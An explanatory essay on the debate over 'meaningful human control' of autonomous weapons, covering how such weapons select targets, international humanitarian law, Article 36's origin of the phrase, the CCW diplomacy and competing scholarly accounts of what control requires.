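# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, and how defence firms have adopted its language

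## What is an autonomous weapon, and where can a person control it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have debated such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", the demand that people keep real authority over each use of force. The duties this could place on a commander or an operator depend on how the weapons work, and in particular on the steps of an attack in which a person can still act.

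### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is defined by how it functions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes the process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or an electromagnetic signal. Software compares the readings with a target profile, which is a general description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle together with its speed and direction. If the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. The user has chosen a kind of target and a place to look for it, and so cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where (ICRC, 2026).

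The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs American programmes, gives almost the same definition. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, describes them as systems that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input. Parties who disagree about regulation are thus discussing roughly the same weapons, although states in the UN talks still dispute how to characterise them.

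Specialists call selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". The ICRC's 2014 working definition also included acquiring and tracking targets, and an Australian Army article, *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, adopts this longer list. Whether identifying a target belongs on the list is still disputed. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a drone that only steers itself, or homes in on a target a person has already picked, falls outside the ICRC's definition. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio link, but operators still chose the final target groups on their screens, according to a July 2026 Just Security analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

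An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts a landmine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon because the presence or contact of a person or vehicle sets it off without anyone approving the explosion. The American directive defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way but excludes mines from its scope.

A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, although the public often confuses the two. The drone's operator may be far away but still chooses the target and fires. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to approve. It is not itself a weapon, and the ICRC excludes it from its definition of autonomous weapons. This exclusion leaves out much of the influence that software can have on an attack. For example, a person in a piloted aircraft may bomb a target that software ranked first. Just Security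 notes that in the war in Iran, AI has already automated or advised on parts of the targeting process before and after anyone aims and fires a weapon.

The border is also hard to place when a person selects a group of targets. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly came from that formation, the department's directive does not settle whether the operator or the software has selected them.

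### One attack, step by step

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. An armed force might use one against an enemy's air-defence radars.

The attack starts with an objective, which in this case is to disable the air-defence system. Commanders set that objective and decide to hit the system's radars with this munition. At this stage a person can act freely, and can still choose a weapon that would endanger fewer civilians.

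The next thing a person can control is the target profile, in this case the radar signals that will trigger the munition. Its designers may have decided much of this long before the war, leaving the operator to choose among the profiles they supplied. An operator who does not know what else could match the profile has little say in what the munition strikes. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon without knowing which other objects could trigger it.

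The operator then sets the area in which the munition may search for targets and how long it may stay there. A larger area or a longer search leaves more opportunity for circumstances to change, for instance for civilians to move in. The American directive calls for testing and training that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator.

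Launch, or more exactly activation, is the last step that requires a person. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because the law requires people to assess an attack and no later step guarantees them a chance to do so. Similarly, several treaty rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. On this view, the commander has to judge, at activation, every strike the munition might make, against whatever might trigger it, anywhere in the area and at any time until it stops operating.

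An autonomous weapon then identifies, selects and engages a target without anyone's approval. The sensor picks up a radar signal, the software matches it to the profile and selects that radar as the target, and the munition dives at it.

Whether a person can abort an attack depends on the weapon's design, the communications link and the time available. The Department of Defense calls an autonomous weapon "operator-supervised" only if it lets an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Radio jamming can prevent this. Just Security reports that the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous, can operate where radio control does not work. An order to stop would not reach it there. For weapons that users cannot supervise and switch off, the ICRC asks for a self-destruction or self-neutralisation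 mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its purpose.

The last stage is assessment, when people find out what the munition hit. They can no longer change that strike, but they can hold back the next launch, narrow the target profile or shrink the area.

The table compares this sequence with the same mission flown by remote control, with and without a decision-support system.

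| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Piloted drone with decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Person | Person, perhaps with software advice | Person |
| Target profile | None needed | Software may use one to find candidates | Designer and user, before launch |
| Area and duration | Person, adjustable in flight | Person, adjustable in flight | Person, before launch |
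| Launch | Person | Person | Person |
| Identification | Person | Software proposes, person checks | Weapon |
| Selection | Person | Software ranks, person approves | Weapon |
| Engagement | Person | Person | Weapon |
| Abort | Person | Person | Person, if design, link and time allow |
| Assessment | Person | Person, perhaps with software advice | Person |

People therefore have to control an autonomous weapon largely through choices they make before launch. The ICRC's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sorts control measures into controls on the weapon's parameters (such as types of target), controls on the environment of use, and human supervision, which is the only one of the three that requires someone to be watching once the weapon is active.

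### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are often classified by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop must approve each attack, a person on the loop can supervise the weapon and stop it, and a person out of the loop has no part after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised one. Under the American directive, a weapon with a person on the loop is still autonomous, because it can select and engage targets without further input even though the person can override it.

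Labels such as "semi-autonomous" often describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Some systems can already carry out the whole sequence alone, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. A new order could change a drone's label without any change to its hardware.

The labels also don't describe what the person knows or has time to do. A close-in defence gun already in use on ships, for example, fires automatically at incoming missiles while a crew member supervises. The American directive exempts such guns from special senior review, along with other operator-supervised weapons that fire at objects to protect crewed platforms from attacks too sudden or too numerous for slower defences. The supervisor can suspend the firing but has little time to examine any single engagement. Beforehand, though, the crew know what the gun shoots at and what traffic is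 around the ship, and they decide when to switch it on.

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters. It is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. Its range of targets is about as narrow as the gun's, but it searches for them away from its user, who cannot know at launch which radar will be transmitting when it arrives or who will be near that radar.

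The loop labels classify these weapons by whether somebody can stop them, not by how much the users know about the place where the force will land, which can matter more. Suppose a navy activates a weapon that responds only to the sonar signature of one type of enemy submarine, in waters it has good reason to think are empty of other vessels. Nobody is in the loop after activation, yet the user can predict the result fairly well. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a strike based on a symbol on a screen, and cannot check where the symbol came from, is in the loop but may be able to predict much less. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* makes the related point that a user needs to understand both the weapon and the surroundings in which it will operate. Accounts differ on how much understanding and time would make the control meaningful.

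### What the law asks of the person who attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. Three of its rules govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to break either of the other two rules.

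All three depend on circumstances that change. A civilian truck becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front and stops being one afterwards, though it looks the same to a sensor. A soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender is legally protected from attack, but may produce much the same sensor readings as one preparing to fire. The radars in the earlier example are easier, because a military radar is a military objective by its nature and remains one. Even then, proportionality depends on who is near the radar when the munition strikes and on the military value of destroying it at that moment, and there is no agreed formula for weighing one against the other. The ICRC concludes from this that people must make these judgements in context and remain answerable for them.

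The Australian Army article accepts the need for human judgement but argues that existing law already secures it. Commanders weigh the likely presence of civilians and the weapon's limits before they use it, and precautions taken in planning suffice if the planning assumptions hold for the whole deployment, as they may well do in open desert or under the sea. The article adds that people, too, apply the proportionality test with questionable skill. The ICRC replies in effect that instructions issued beforehand are not enough on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. The two disagree about how long a judgement made at activation stays valid. It may stay valid long enough for a gun that defends a ship at sea, but that is much harder to defend for a munition that circles over a town for hours. The ICRC would confine autonomous weapons to situations where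 civilians are absent.

### The treaty under which states discuss these weapons

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. No protocol deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discuss them in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The convention works by consensus, so individual countries can block a proposal that many others support, according to the news outlet Anews.

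## Where did the phrase come from, and why did campaigns organise around it?

Article 36, a British non-profit group that works for public scrutiny of weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, about a year before the CCW's members first met to discuss autonomous weapons. The group is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Some governments have since argued that these reviews are a sufficient answer to autonomous weapons, but the group disagrees.

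### A British pledge and its gaps

Others had spoken of human control over weapons before the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared. In 2010 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a network of experts on military robots, convened a meeting in Berlin that warned of a loss of human control over lethal force and the conduct of war. The 2012 version of the American directive used the words "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records both uses and credits Article 36 with the full phrase.

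On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, the minister who spoke for the Ministry of Defence in the House of Lords, said that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Article 36 responded in *Killer Robots* (2013), which compared this pledge with a doctrine note the ministry had issued in 2011. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, without recourse to higher human authority. The ministry said this would be entirely legal, provided it could show that the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of IHL.

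A government could hold to both the pledge and the note, despite their apparent contradiction, because somebody would still choose the aircraft's mission. Article 36 pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which no person sets any parameters. A promise of plain "human control" therefore rules out almost nothing.

The group asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed some minimum requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

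Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a new international coalition of non-governmental organisations (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, told reporters that the UK government needed a policy requiring "meaningful human control over every individual attack" (International Business Times UK, *Rage Against The Machines*).

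That November the group took its argument to Geneva in a memo for CCW delegates, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. The group asked them to consider a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is in the loop, since the weapon does not fire unless they press the button, but they have no grounds for pressing it or refusing to. The group described the other extreme as a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back to an operator, which no state is likely to defend. The practical question was what states would accept between these extremes.

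In the memo, Article 36 then turned to a weapon already in service, the sensor-fused shell, such as the German SMArt 155. Gunners fire it over an area that a commander has chosen. Its sensors search for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. The commander knows the area's size and position, and little time should pass between setting it and the strike. But tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines. Article 36 asked states to explain in detail how they ensured control over such weapons and, if they could not explain this, on what basis they could make assurances about future ones. It also warned them not to judge what is acceptable by what producers or users claim is technically feasible.

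### What each part of the phrase was for

"Meaningful" sets a threshold for human control, which must be present and substantive. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) derives this from two premises. A machine that applies force with no human control is broadly unacceptable, and a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word does not specify how much control is enough, and Article 36 acknowledged that it mainly signals that the necessary control needs further definition.

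The group considered "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary", and conceded that each would leave the same question unanswered. It preferred "meaningful" because "appropriate" depends on context, "effective" and "sufficient" are driven by outcomes, and "meaningful" suggests human meaning rather than an administrative or technical step. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) adds that "meaningful" arguably brings in the right to dignity, while "sufficient" implies a minimum. Most of these differences are slight, but the objection to "appropriate" matters more in practice, because a ministry held to that standard could decide, weapon by weapon, that the context calls for very little control.

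The word "human" reflects the view that international humanitarian law addresses only human beings. Article 36 cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who made this point at an ICRC meeting in 2014, and considers it a mistake to ask, as diplomats often do, whether an autonomous weapon will be able to follow the law. If engineers program a weapon to fire at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles, it runs a process rather than applying the rule of distinction, and the commander must anticipate the results of that process when judging whether the attack is lawful.

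This rules out a reply that the British doctrine note had left open, that machines might eventually be able to apply the rules themselves. The ministry had described proportionality and distinction as problems that are hard for a machine to "solve", and thought that the necessary artificial intelligence might arrive in less than fifteen years. Article 36 answered that software cannot definitively solve these rules, because they require a moral judgement about when the expected civilian harm becomes excessive. On this view, a weapon that performed as well as a good officer would still not satisfy the demand for meaningful human control, so the phrase commits its users to more than a claim about accuracy. People who care only about the number of civilians killed may not accept that view.

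Campaigners chose the word "control" over "judgment". Article 36 explains that it does not reject the need for human judgement but regards control as the means of applying that judgement to how a weapon operates. The Campaign takes much the same position in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020), a set of answers that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School prepared for the coalition. Docherty points out that judgement concerns thought rather than action. An officer could judge correctly that an attack had become unlawful and have no way to stop it. Docherty also rejects "intervention", because a person who can interfere with a process does not necessarily direct it.

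The last part, "over individual attacks", ties the demand to the unit to which commanders must already apply IHL. An attack may involve several strikes on several objects, so the phrase does not require a person to trigger each shot separately. But an attack needs limits in space and time, and Article 36 argues that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. The group feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack. If lawyers came to treat a week of strikes across a province as one attack, a single approval would cover them all, and a commander might judge the operation lawful on balance even though some of the strikes were not.

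The words "individual attacks" were the first to drop out of the phrase. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were using it without them, so that some meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over critical functions or over attacks. The Campaign later used "the use of force" instead. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that this wording covers policing as well as war, and includes decisions that algorithms make at earlier stages of targeting. It is broader than the original, but "the use of force" has no set scale, and Article 36 had chosen "individual attacks" to prevent one approval from covering too much.

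### Why a coalition could organise around it

The groups that came to Geneva under the Campaign's name in 2014 had varied concerns. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, lists among them Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash scientists and veterans of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. They wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and a treaty normally has to define what it bans.

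Defining the weapons was difficult. The CCW had invented the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" to structure its own work, but in 2017 it still had no working definition. Some delegations used the term for a broad class of weapons, some of which might be unacceptable, while others reserved it for the unacceptable ones. According to Article 36, some states also tried to write into their definitions that such weapons "do not exist yet", which kept everything in their arsenals out of the discussion. A definition based on technology would also have had to anticipate machines that nobody had built.

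Article 36 proposed that states describe the control people must keep over weapons, rather than the features machines must not have. Its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) called for a treaty that would create a positive obligation of meaningful human control over individual attacks and "by doing so" prohibit weapons that operate without it. Lawyers could then ask whether any new design allowed such control, whatever its sensors or software. But the group admitted in 2017 that a description of control would probably consist of several tests of sufficiency and was unlikely to yield a single hard boundary.

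Demanding human control also left governments with more to explain. A ministry can oppose a ban by saying that the weapons are hypothetical or that existing law is adequate, as the British government did. Opposing human control is much harder, and a government that has endorsed it can expect to be asked what it consists of. Campaigners presented their demand as something states already accepted. Article 36's *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems*, its update of the memo for the May 2014 meeting, began from the expectation that people control when, where and how weapons are used. In a 2015 briefing, Article 36 said the principle appeared to be in line with British policy, provided that control meant more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

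The tactic had limited success in obtaining explanations. According to Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*, by 2016 the British government had gone further and said that it would not develop lethal autonomous weapons systems, but it had still not explained what human control involved. Its idea of these systems was also so narrow and futuristic that the promise might rule out little.

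The phrase could also unite objections that rest on different grounds. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a memorandum for the CCW meeting of April 2016, sets them out. The moral objection is that a machine cannot comprehend the value of a life, and that empathy can restrain killing only if a person decides whom to target and when to fire. The legal objection concerns distinction and proportionality, which often depend on subtle cues, such as tone of voice or body language, and on case-by-case judgement.

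The objection about accountability is based on the rules on criminal liability. A commander who had no control over a weapon would escape direct liability for an unlawful strike because the weapon had operated independently. In most cases the commander would also escape command responsibility, which requires the ability to prevent or punish the act, because nobody can punish a machine. But if control were a legal duty, a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without that control, even if the weapon had hit no unlawful target.

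In each case no person is in control, so a philosopher worried about dignity and a prosecutor worried about evidence could support the same wording. The landmine campaigners would have found the idea familiar. Human Rights Watch traces it to a Hague convention of 1907, which prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that neither treaty contains the phrase "meaningful human control", but under both, whether a mine is allowed depends partly on a person's control over it.

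Finally, states could support the principle before they agreed on its content. The political scientist Heather Roff and the group's managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, another briefing for the April 2016 meeting, that the particulars had been left open "so as to foster conversation and agreement". UNIDIR had already suggested that a precise definition might not be necessary, since the law of war has long relied on expressions such as "unnecessary suffering" that no treaty defines.

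### How far the phrase spread

The CCW held its first meeting on autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014. Human control over targeting and attack decisions was the main point of agreement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* (2014). Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a reporter from the Arms Control Association that there was "a lot of interest" in the idea that people must keep meaningful control over each attack. An American official told the same reporter that it was premature to consider where the discussions might lead.

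Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at these meetings in 2014, and at least 27 in 2015. Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control. Croatia said that an international ban on weapons without such control should not be unthinkable. The Czech Republic agreed that a decision to end somebody's life must remain under meaningful human control, but said the hard part was establishing what this would entail.

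These numbers come from a member of the Campaign and do not measure support for a treaty. They include states that called the control "appropriate" or "effective", and at least 18 states asked for further discussion. By November 2015 only nine states had called for a pre-emptive ban. The gap between nine and 27 is probably the best evidence of how the phrase helped the coalition, since it gave governments that were unwilling to back a ban something related they could say.

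The phrase was also used outside the CCW. In 2015 the treaty body of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. The same year, the Center for a New American Security published a working paper on the concept and noted that supporters of a ban had coined the phrase (CNAS, 2015). It featured heavily in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on states' views, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025).

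In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed the principle that people must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that the international consensus goes no further, and that even those who favour requiring meaningful human control have not settled what that would involve.

### From a ban to a demand in two tiers

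The Campaign's aim was simpler when it began in 2013. According to UNA-UK (2018), the British United Nations association and a member of the coalition, the founders wanted states to pre-emptively ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The CCW's members had set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them. Article 36 had treated the ban as part of a broader duty of human control from the start, and the whole coalition adopted a similar approach in November 2019.

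Docherty explains that the proposed treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, including weapons already in service. Its parties would accept a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Under that obligation, the first tier would prohibit weapons that are unacceptable by their nature, and the second would regulate all the others so that people use them only with meaningful control.

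The first tier contains two prohibitions. One covers weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Docherty's example is a system too complex for its users to understand, such as one that applies force on the basis of machine learning. Read broadly, this would prohibit much of modern target recognition. Human Rights Watch's wording is narrower, referring to complex systems whose machine-learning algorithms would produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. The other prohibition covers weapons that select and engage people. These weapons would have to represent a person as a pattern of weight, heat or sound, which the Campaign regards as a violation of dignity. The pattern could also discriminate by age, gender or race.

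The second tier might require operators to understand a weapon before they activate it, set minimum standards of predictability and reliability, or limit how long and where the weapon may operate. Docherty discusses Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which detect incoming rockets or missiles and shoot them down. Both work within tight parameters in relatively controlled surroundings, fire at munitions rather than people, and allow a person to override them. She expects a treaty would be unlikely to restrict them. With two tiers, the Campaign can answer governments that fear for their air defences without giving up the prohibitions.

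The ban on targeting people also shows a limit of the phrase, because it applies whether or not the weapon operates under meaningful human control. An army could train its operators, give them time and a reliable way to abort, and still not be allowed to use a weapon that recognises people by their body heat. Docherty makes meaningful human control central to the whole treaty, but this ban rests on dignity, so Human Rights Watch's report separates control-based bans from dignity-based ones. A government can accept everything the Campaign says about control and still reject this ban. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, a briefing the Campaign issued in August 2026 under its shortened name, Stop Killer Robots, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument but objects that the text before the UN group does not address anti-personnel systems. It adds that meaningful human control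 "risks being downplayed" as the talks concentrate on compliance with existing law.

### Can anyone claim the phrase?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Roff, who helped develop the concept. In her 2024 essay *Magnifying human confusion*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she reports that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. The remark rests on her account alone, but it differs little from the 2016 briefing she and Moyes published, which describes the concept as a space for discussion and negotiation.

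Her more serious complaint is that the concept's meaning keeps changing. In her view, it always referred to the processes and rules by which people govern the use of weapons, never to physical control, which no army has had over a weapon after release since the days of the sling. Many participants nevertheless came to treat it as a demand for somebody to push a button. Roff thinks this reading could perversely favour an unguided bomb over a more accurate weapon merely because a person released the bomb. In a December 2016 paper for CCW delegates, she also argued that meaningful human control and the American "appropriate human judgment" amount to the same thing. She imagines a combat aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses a munition, fires it and returns home. She writes that this aircraft could be completely permissible by standards associated with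 meaningful human control, although it might also fail them.

If one of the concept's own developers can say this, a government or a manufacturer can too. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that some people would consider control sufficient if engineers designed a system well and ensured it worked predictably, with nobody in the loop for each attack. Israel told the CCW that appropriate human judgement already enters a weapon at the design, testing and deployment stages, so a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary. A stricter reading creates a different problem. The analyst Paul Scharre observed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the May 2014 meeting.

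Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, goes further and blames the word "meaningful" for much of the failure to agree on rules. He writes that some supporters of a total ban take it to mean a hand on the trigger, while for others an engineer who codes a targeting function years earlier exercises some of the control. He also finds the concept passive, because a user may have a kill switch and never be obliged to think about using it. He proposes "mindful" human control, which would require a user to be present, undistracted and aware of their own biases. For example, the weapon's interface might require the user to check other sources for signs of civilians nearby before approving an attack.

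Holland Michel's point about passivity is good, but his diagnosis of the deadlock is less convincing. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States objects to a focus on "control", and a new adjective would not meet that objection. Docherty blames a few military powers, which have used the consensus rule to block a mandate for negotiations. "Mindful" would need as much definition as "meaningful", and a weapons reviewer would struggle to test an operator's state of mind in advance. Holland Michel himself concedes that it may be too late to change the term.

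The campaign group Article 36 has responded to the charge of vagueness by saying that critics who fixate on the word "meaningful" miss the point, since any other adjective would be just as vague until states defined the control they consider necessary. In its *Remarks to session on ‘Characteristics of LAWS’* (2015), the group also told the CCW that it "certainly" did not see meaningful human control as a framework for developing fully autonomous weapons. It expected that control over such weapons would be very difficult to show, and held that nobody should develop or use a weapon over which they cannot demonstrate it. Under this rule, a government or company that used the phrase would have to prove its claim rather than offer a general assurance.

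Docherty replies that courts already apply standards as open as this one, such as "effective control", which become clearer through judgments, commentaries and the positions that governments take. The history of that standard supports her, though it also shows what the campaigners still lack. As Human Rights Watch recounts, Nicaragua argued before the International Court of Justice that the United States was responsible for the acts of the contra rebels because it had financed, trained and equipped them and selected their targets. In 1986 the court found that this did not amount to effective control, but did not explain what would have. It clarified the standard further in 2007, in a case about genocide.

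An open term can acquire a usable meaning, but in that example it took 21 years and a court with the authority to decide. The meaning can also turn out narrower than those who invoked the term had hoped. No treaty establishes meaningful human control and no court applies it, so governments and manufacturers can use the phrase without having to demonstrate anything.

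## What would make human control "meaningful"?

A well-trained, well-informed person who watches a weapon and approves each of its actions clearly has meaningful control over it, unlike someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. For cases between these extremes, the law scholar Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, finds nearly as many views of what meaningful control entails as there are writers on the subject.

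The main accounts differ on whether a person must be able to act after launch. They also differ on whether control has to lie with the operator, in the weapon, or across the whole organisation that plans and carries out an attack.

### Information and the decision to attack

ICRAC, the network of robotics experts, proposed the strictest standards in May 2014. Under them, a commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to anything that has changed since planning. The commander must also think actively about the attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether the attack is necessary and what else it might damage. Finally, there must be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

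*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper by Horowitz and Scharre (2015) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), develops Scharre's objection that many uncontroversial weapons would fail this test. Soldiers have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. The test would also fail to identify what is new about autonomy.

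They therefore started from current practice. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may have had no part in choosing it, because commanders, lawyers and staff officers did that beforehand. In at least 30 countries, crews switch on and supervise automatic defences against missiles, rockets or aircraft.

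Horowitz and Scharre consider people to be in control in all these cases, and derive three components of meaningful human control from what the cases share. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Sound design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

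This account permits a missile that nobody can recall after launch, as long as its users understand how it behaves and what its limits are. It excludes a person who presses a button when a light comes on, a weapon that engineers have not tested properly, and a weapon whose operators lack training. No single person needs to have all the information. One officer may choose a target and another release the bomb, with each responsible for their own part.

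A standard taken from current practice can hardly be used to criticise that practice, which is a weakness if some weapons already in service are part of the problem. In most of the examples, a person chose the particular aircraft or building to be hit, which the user of an autonomous weapon does not do. Only the defensive systems resemble autonomous weapons in this respect, and they fire at objects that are rarely mistaken for civilian traffic. In an April 2015 statement, CNAS itself described the components as a guide to how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

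### Area, time and predictability

Article 36 set out four elements of meaningful human control in its 2016 paper on the subject:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works.
- The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use.
- A person must exercise judgement and act in good time, with a potential for timely intervention.
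- There must be accountability, which extends beyond the commander to those who produce and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

The group's most useful argument is that predictability depends mainly on how the weapon interacts with its surroundings. A munition may respond to a given heat pattern the same way every time and still surprise its user, who doesn't know what will give off that pattern. Larger areas and longer searches therefore reduce human control, although a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land. A long search also creates another problem, because the commander's intentions may change after the launch.

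Article 36 would let a commander launch a weapon and take no further part if the information were good and the attack short. For a weapon that operates longer, the group writes only that some capacity to intervene "may be necessary". In its example, a weapon attacks the individual vehicles of an enemy group. Using the weapon might be reasonable if the vehicles are in a confined area that the commander knows about. As they spread out, the commander knows less about their surroundings, until at some point a legal assessment is no longer reasonable. Article 36 concedes that this point cannot be determined from the law or from the elements of human control the group proposes.

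In 2020, SIPRI and the ICRC published a joint scheme with three kinds of control: controls on the weapon, controls on its environment, and human supervision. These are meant to reduce unpredictability or compensate for it. If they can compensate, a force might make up for a weapon being less predictable by using it in an emptier environment or supervising it more closely. A 2016 ICRC statement, which Crootof quotes, gives a fuller list of things to control: the task, the targets, the surroundings, the area and time of operation, the scope for oversight, and the ability to deactivate the weapon "if need be".

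An outsider could check most of these measures. An inspector can read a maximum search time in a weapon's settings, but cannot easily establish whether a commander was well informed. The measures were proposed as the basis for limits that states would agree internationally, so what the scheme forbids depends on the values states set for each measure. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, proposes a similar test based on time, geography and discernment.

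### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, approach the problem through moral responsibility. They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires that the process that produced the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows they should help someone in the street but can't bring themselves to go out fails the first requirement, and a brainwashed person fails the second.

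Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and adapt both requirements to it. Their first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a commander relies on a system to detect children at a target. The system tracks their presence if it would report them when they are there and not when they are absent. It must also track the commander's reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed.

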